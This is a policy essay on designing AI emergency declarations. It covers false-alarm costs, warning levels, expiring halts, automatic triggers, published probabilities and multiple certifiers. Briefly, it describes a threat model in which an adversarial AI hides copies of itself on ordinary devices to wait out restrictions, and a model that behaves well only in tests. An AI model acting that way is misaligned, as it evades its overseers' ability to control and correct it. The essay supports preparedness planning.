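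Even a very good certifier would raise mostly false alarms at these thresholds. If it ordered two short halts a year, each with a 10% chance that the danger was real, there would be a 35% chance that all ten halts in its first five years were false alarms, so it could not rely on correct alarms to earn public trust.

### The argument over early false alarms

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, warns that false positives "erode credibility" and create pressure to relax standards, while false negatives let harm build up unnoticed. This implies that both *K* and *M* are substantial, but Mengesha doesn't estimate either. The warning rests mainly on analogy with other fields, and even for tornado warnings the evidence of a cry-wolf effect is mixed. The effect is most plausible for a new certifier, because people will learn more from each mistake when they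 have no past record to judge the certifier by.

A certifier that stays silent to protect its credibility also takes a risk. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of differing opinions about AI risk, found six speakers who argued that complacency and denial delay work on AI safety, partly because no AI catastrophe has happened yet. The study doesn't test this claim. If the speakers are right, a certifier that waits until it is certain may find that nobody has prepared to respond.

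Other critics object to alarms about catastrophe, true or false. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that such narratives hide present harms, including strain on electricity grids, exploited workers and invasive surveillance. It adds that, depending on their design, licensing rules and limits on computing power can favour established laboratories over smaller competitors. In the cost-loss rule, these harms belong in *C*, because a correct alarm could cause them too.

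Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5% probability of the worst case should make loss of control a security priority. That figure is close to the 4.5% in the example, but it would not work as a trigger, because it has no time period attached and because making a risk a priority is much less drastic than halting a model.

Several designs might let a certifier act early and lose less trust when it is wrong. None has been tested in a real AI emergency, so the support for them comes from theory and other fields.

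| Design | Closest support | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| Graded warning levels | US terror alerts | One real system, which failed |
| Halts that expire | The calculation above and US emergency law | Theory, and a warning from practice |
| Finding separate from response | H1N1 in 2009 | One case |
| Published probability and reasons | Experiments on weather decisions | Direct evidence, but with low stakes |
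| Retraction rules | Terror alerts and false sirens | Analogy |
| Scored practice forecasts | Weather forecasting | Analogy |
| Automatic triggers | Stock exchanges and nuclear reactors | Analogy |
| Several decision-makers | WHO's committees | A few cases |

### Warning levels that lost their meaning

Graded levels let a certifier express some concern without declaring a full emergency. The United States used them for terrorism from 2002 to 2011 in its Homeland Security Advisory System, which had five colours from green (low risk of attack) to red (severe risk). Shapiro and Cohen (2007), in *Color Bind*, found that the presidential directive behind the system never defined "high" or "severe" risk, although a government plan from January 2001 had described the intelligence that would trigger each level of alert. The directive also combined the likelihood of an attack with its gravity, so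 the same colour could mean a likely small attack or an unlikely huge one.

By mid-2007 officials had issued eight orange alerts, including one in August 2004 that covered only financial institutions in New York, New Jersey and Washington, D.C. They had never lowered the national level below yellow. In November 2010 the Department of Homeland Security still listed the country at yellow and airlines at orange. An alert level that rarely changes gives people no reason to change what they do.

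None of the eight orange alerts ended because the authorities had broken up a terrorist cell. The alerts may still have been justified. If each had carried a 10% chance of an attack, there would have been a 43% chance that all eight would pass without one. But the public couldn't tell a reasonable precaution from a baseless alarm, because the government gave no probabilities and little evidence. In August 2004, three months before a presidential election, 38% of likely voters surveyed said the alerts might be used for political reasons.

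The alerts also gave people little to do. One in May 2003 named nuclear plants, dams, petrol stations, trains and banks among the possible targets, and suggested that businesses consider installing caller ID. Planners had expected public agencies to write their own protocols for each colour within a year, but the agencies never did. In *Modifying the Color-Coded Threat Alert System*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2009) argued that an alert is ineffective if it creates dread without giving people anything to do.

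Shapiro and Cohen blame the failure on the lack of any way to build trust or win it back. They wanted the federal government to negotiate in advance with states and companies what each would do at every level. According to Security Debrief, a 2009 task force recommended lowering the normal alert level and issuing alerts for particular regions and industries, with reasons and practical advice. Security Magazine's *Homeland Security May End Color Coded Alert System* (2010) reports that the task force was split on whether to keep the system. One failed system can't show which of its flaws did the most damage, but several would be easy to repeat.

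Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose levels from 0 to 5 for loss of control, with written criteria that the colours lacked. Level 1 covers warning signs seen only in research, level 3 covers a consistent pattern in products that people use, and level 5 means that control has fundamentally failed. Level 0 requires that no warning signs have appeared, even in research. According to the same report, all seven of its warning signs already have, so level 0 is as unreachable as green was. Incidents also accumulate, so the level could never fall unless the certifier counted only those from a fixed recent period.

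The criteria may also omit the most important factor. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma explained that the jump from level 3 to level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the problem. The published criteria for those two levels do not mention this.

A Chinese framework ties its levels more closely to action. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the "yellow lines" and "red lines" that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI set out in 2025. A developer whose model approaches a yellow line should add protections and oversight, and crossing a red line can lead to restrictions on developing or releasing the model. The framework is voluntary, so it is unclear what a company would do if its best product crossed a red line.

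### Halts that expire and alarms that end

A halt with an expiry date limits the damage from a false alarm, but only if officials can't renew it out of habit. President Trump declared a "National Energy Emergency" on his first day back in office and extended it for another year in January 2026 without offering further explanation, according to Lawfare. A 1976 law let Congress rein in such declarations by a vote, but the Supreme Court struck down that power in 1983, according to The New Republic's *How Trump's "Emergency" Powers Could Become Permanent*. A proposal published in The Fulcrum would require Congress to approve any emergency lasting more than 30 days, so an emergency would end if Congress did nothing.

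AI raises the opposite worry, that a halt might end too soon. Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidental loss of control, such as agents caught in a harmful feedback loop, from adversarial loss of control, in which an AI system works against its operators. Disconnecting the agents may be enough to end an accident. An adversarial system might hide copies of itself on ordinary devices and restart when the restrictions end, so Gruetzemacher would keep the restrictions in place until someone verifies that the threat has gone. Such a system could wait out restrictions that had a fixed expiry date.

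The law could let an ordinary halt lapse unless a second body approved it, but keep a halt on a suspected adversarial system in force until a second body lifted it. Officials would then be tempted to call every case adversarial, so a court or another independent body would have to approve that label within days.

The certifier also needs a way to end a false alarm. A retraction rule would require it to state, when it makes a declaration, what evidence would lead it to withdraw the declaration and how soon it would explain a mistake. In the worked example, if a prompt explanation halved *K*, the threshold for the short halt would fall from 4.5% to about 3%. Assuming that an explanation would help this much may be optimistic, since the residents of Carnation knew why their siren kept sounding and stopped responding anyway.

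A certifier that wants to repair its reputation may retract an alarm too early, especially if the model has learned to behave well in tests. Setting the conditions for retraction in advance would reduce that temptation. The rule should also distinguish mistaken alarms from those retracted because the developer found and fixed a dangerous fault during the halt. In the second case, the certifier should publish evidence of the fault so that people don't count the case as a false alarm.

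### Separating the finding from the response

During the H1N1 pandemic, the consequences of declaring phase 6 made WHO's advisers want more certainty about a question of fact. An AI certifier could avoid this by deciding only whether a model had crossed a threshold and leaving ministers to choose the response. The risk is that nobody responds to the certifier's finding. The Future Society points out that California, New York and the EU require incident reports, but no US federal plan governs what happens when a system crosses a dangerous threshold. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Whittaker reports in *Preparing for AI Emergencies* that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience concluded that the British government lacks the powers to intervene in a crisis.

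Plans made in advance would help link a finding to a response. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) borrowed this idea from counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, where officials prepare for threats whose form and timing they can't predict. Mengesha proposes a registry in which AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file their planned responses to a set of scenarios. A public authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies might also post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own triggers were met.

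As evidence for the registry, Mengesha cites experimental games about avoiding a climate catastrophe, in which players stopped cooperating when they didn't know where the threshold for disaster lay. Mengesha infers that AI companies would coordinate better if they could see one another's intended responses, but the games did not test a registry. A company could also protect its bond by filing a trigger so high or so vague that it would never be met, so the authority would need enough expertise to reject such plans.

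*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) uses the developer's own claims as the trigger. Before releasing a model, the developer would write a "national security case" for it. If any later event weakened a claim in that document, the developer would have to notify the government within 24 hours of discovering the event, even if no one had been hurt. However, a developer that claims less will have less to report, so a regulator would have to reject any case that claims too little before the model is released.

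### Publishing probabilities and practising them

Publishing a probability has the best experimental support of these designs, but the weather experiments involved small stakes and familiar dangers. AI experts might give estimates of 1%, 5% and 20% for the same threat, and a minister could pick whichever suited the government.

Those three estimates average 8.7%, which is enough to justify the short halt in the example but not the long one. The certifier could publish the range, the average and a recommendation together.

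Publishing the reasons is harder, because they may reveal a security flaw or a trade secret. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal framework under which a developer would write its own safety report and choose what to remove. Khan examined the proposal and recommends also filing a full confidential version with a regulator and appointing someone to settle disputes over what the public can see. That would let an outsider check the evidence, which the public could not do with the terror alerts.

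The certifier could build a track record before its first emergency by making practice forecasts, such as whether a new model will pass a hacking test or whether investigators will confirm a reported incident within a month. Outsiders could calculate its Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. For events that happen 10% of the time, a forecaster who always says 10% scores 0.09, one who always says 50% scores 0.25, and one who always says 0% scores 0.10.

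The gap between 0.09 and 0.10 is so small that it would take well over 100 such questions to tell a careful forecaster from one who dismisses every danger. Skill at predicting test results also may not carry over to predicting catastrophes. Still, a good score would show that the certifier's small probabilities are informative, and a bad one would be a useful warning.

In RAND's "Day After AGI" crisis exercises, participants act as a committee of the US National Security Council and recommend a response to an invented AI crisis. The exercises can expose confusion over who does what, but they can't show whether participants would recognise a real emergency, because the organisers supply the facts.

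### Automatic triggers and expert judgement

Chatham House recommends emergency powers that activate automatically under conditions defined in advance. This would remove the decision delay and the official's fear of blame. Gruetzemacher compares such triggers to the rules that halt stock trading when prices plunge and shut down nuclear reactors when readings pass a safety limit. One weakness of the comparison is that there is no agreed measure of loss of control, whereas an exchange can see its prices.

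Gruetzemacher also wants these circuit breakers to disconnect the AI system if they themselves fail. This protects against missed alarms but turns every malfunction into a false alarm, as with Carnation's siren.

How much to automate should depend on how much harm the response itself would do. Gruetzemacher argues that isolating a single data centre can be automatic, but that shutting down power grids needs very strong evidence and approval at the highest political level, because it could cut off food, water and medical care for billions of people. If an AI system has already damaged people's ability to respond, however, Gruetzemacher thinks an automatic trigger with an extreme threshold might be useful.

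Limits on computing power are easier to automate because they use a measurable number. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the proposed maximum. The proposal sets low limits because nobody knows what scale is dangerous and a limit set too high could be disastrous. Under the cost-loss rule, an enormous *L* justifies acting even when the probability of harm is low.

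Such limits go out of date because better algorithms produce more capable models from the same amount of computing. Scher and colleagues would therefore let the parties change the limits. Experts would still have to use their judgement, but they could do so before a crisis rather than during one.

### Who decides, and who could misuse the power

A single decision-maker can act quickly, as Tedros did over Ebola in 2026, but could also declare an emergency for political reasons. The Cato Institute objects that the Trump administration has treated the president's judgement that an emergency exists as almost unreviewable by courts. *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025) notes that existing American powers include shutting down communications facilities and freezing people's assets without a judge's approval. A government could similarly use a power to halt AI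 models to punish a company that had offended it. The cost-loss rule does not account for this risk because it assumes the certifier is honest.

Supporters of emergency powers answer that the law can restrict them. Chachko and Linos, replying to critics on the law blog Notice & Comment, defend wider use of such powers in economic policy under strict limits. Chatham House would subject AI emergency powers to courts and transparency rules. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement carries some risk of authoritarian abuse, but they think the current path carries more. None of them shows that the limits would hold, and the history of American emergency declarations gives reason to doubt it.

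Sharing the decision among several people makes abuse harder, but it can cause delay. Suppose three certifiers examine each suspected emergency independently, each with a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%.

| Certifiers needed to order a halt | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99% | 27% |
| Any two | 90% | 2.8% |
| All three | 51% | 0.1% |

With the costs in the worked example, a short halt should require two certifiers if fewer than about 11% of suspected emergencies are real. If more are real, any one certifier should be able to order it. For a long halt, the threshold is about 33%. A law could therefore let one certifier start a short halt after an initial check has removed the weakest cases, and require two for a long halt.

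These figures assume that the certifiers make mistakes independently. If all three rely on the same developer's report, they will tend to be wrong together, and extra votes will add little. Evidence from victims, cloud companies and whistleblowers would help more. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI has called for mandatory incident reports and a power to investigate serious incidents, which would let a certifier collect evidence the developer had not selected.
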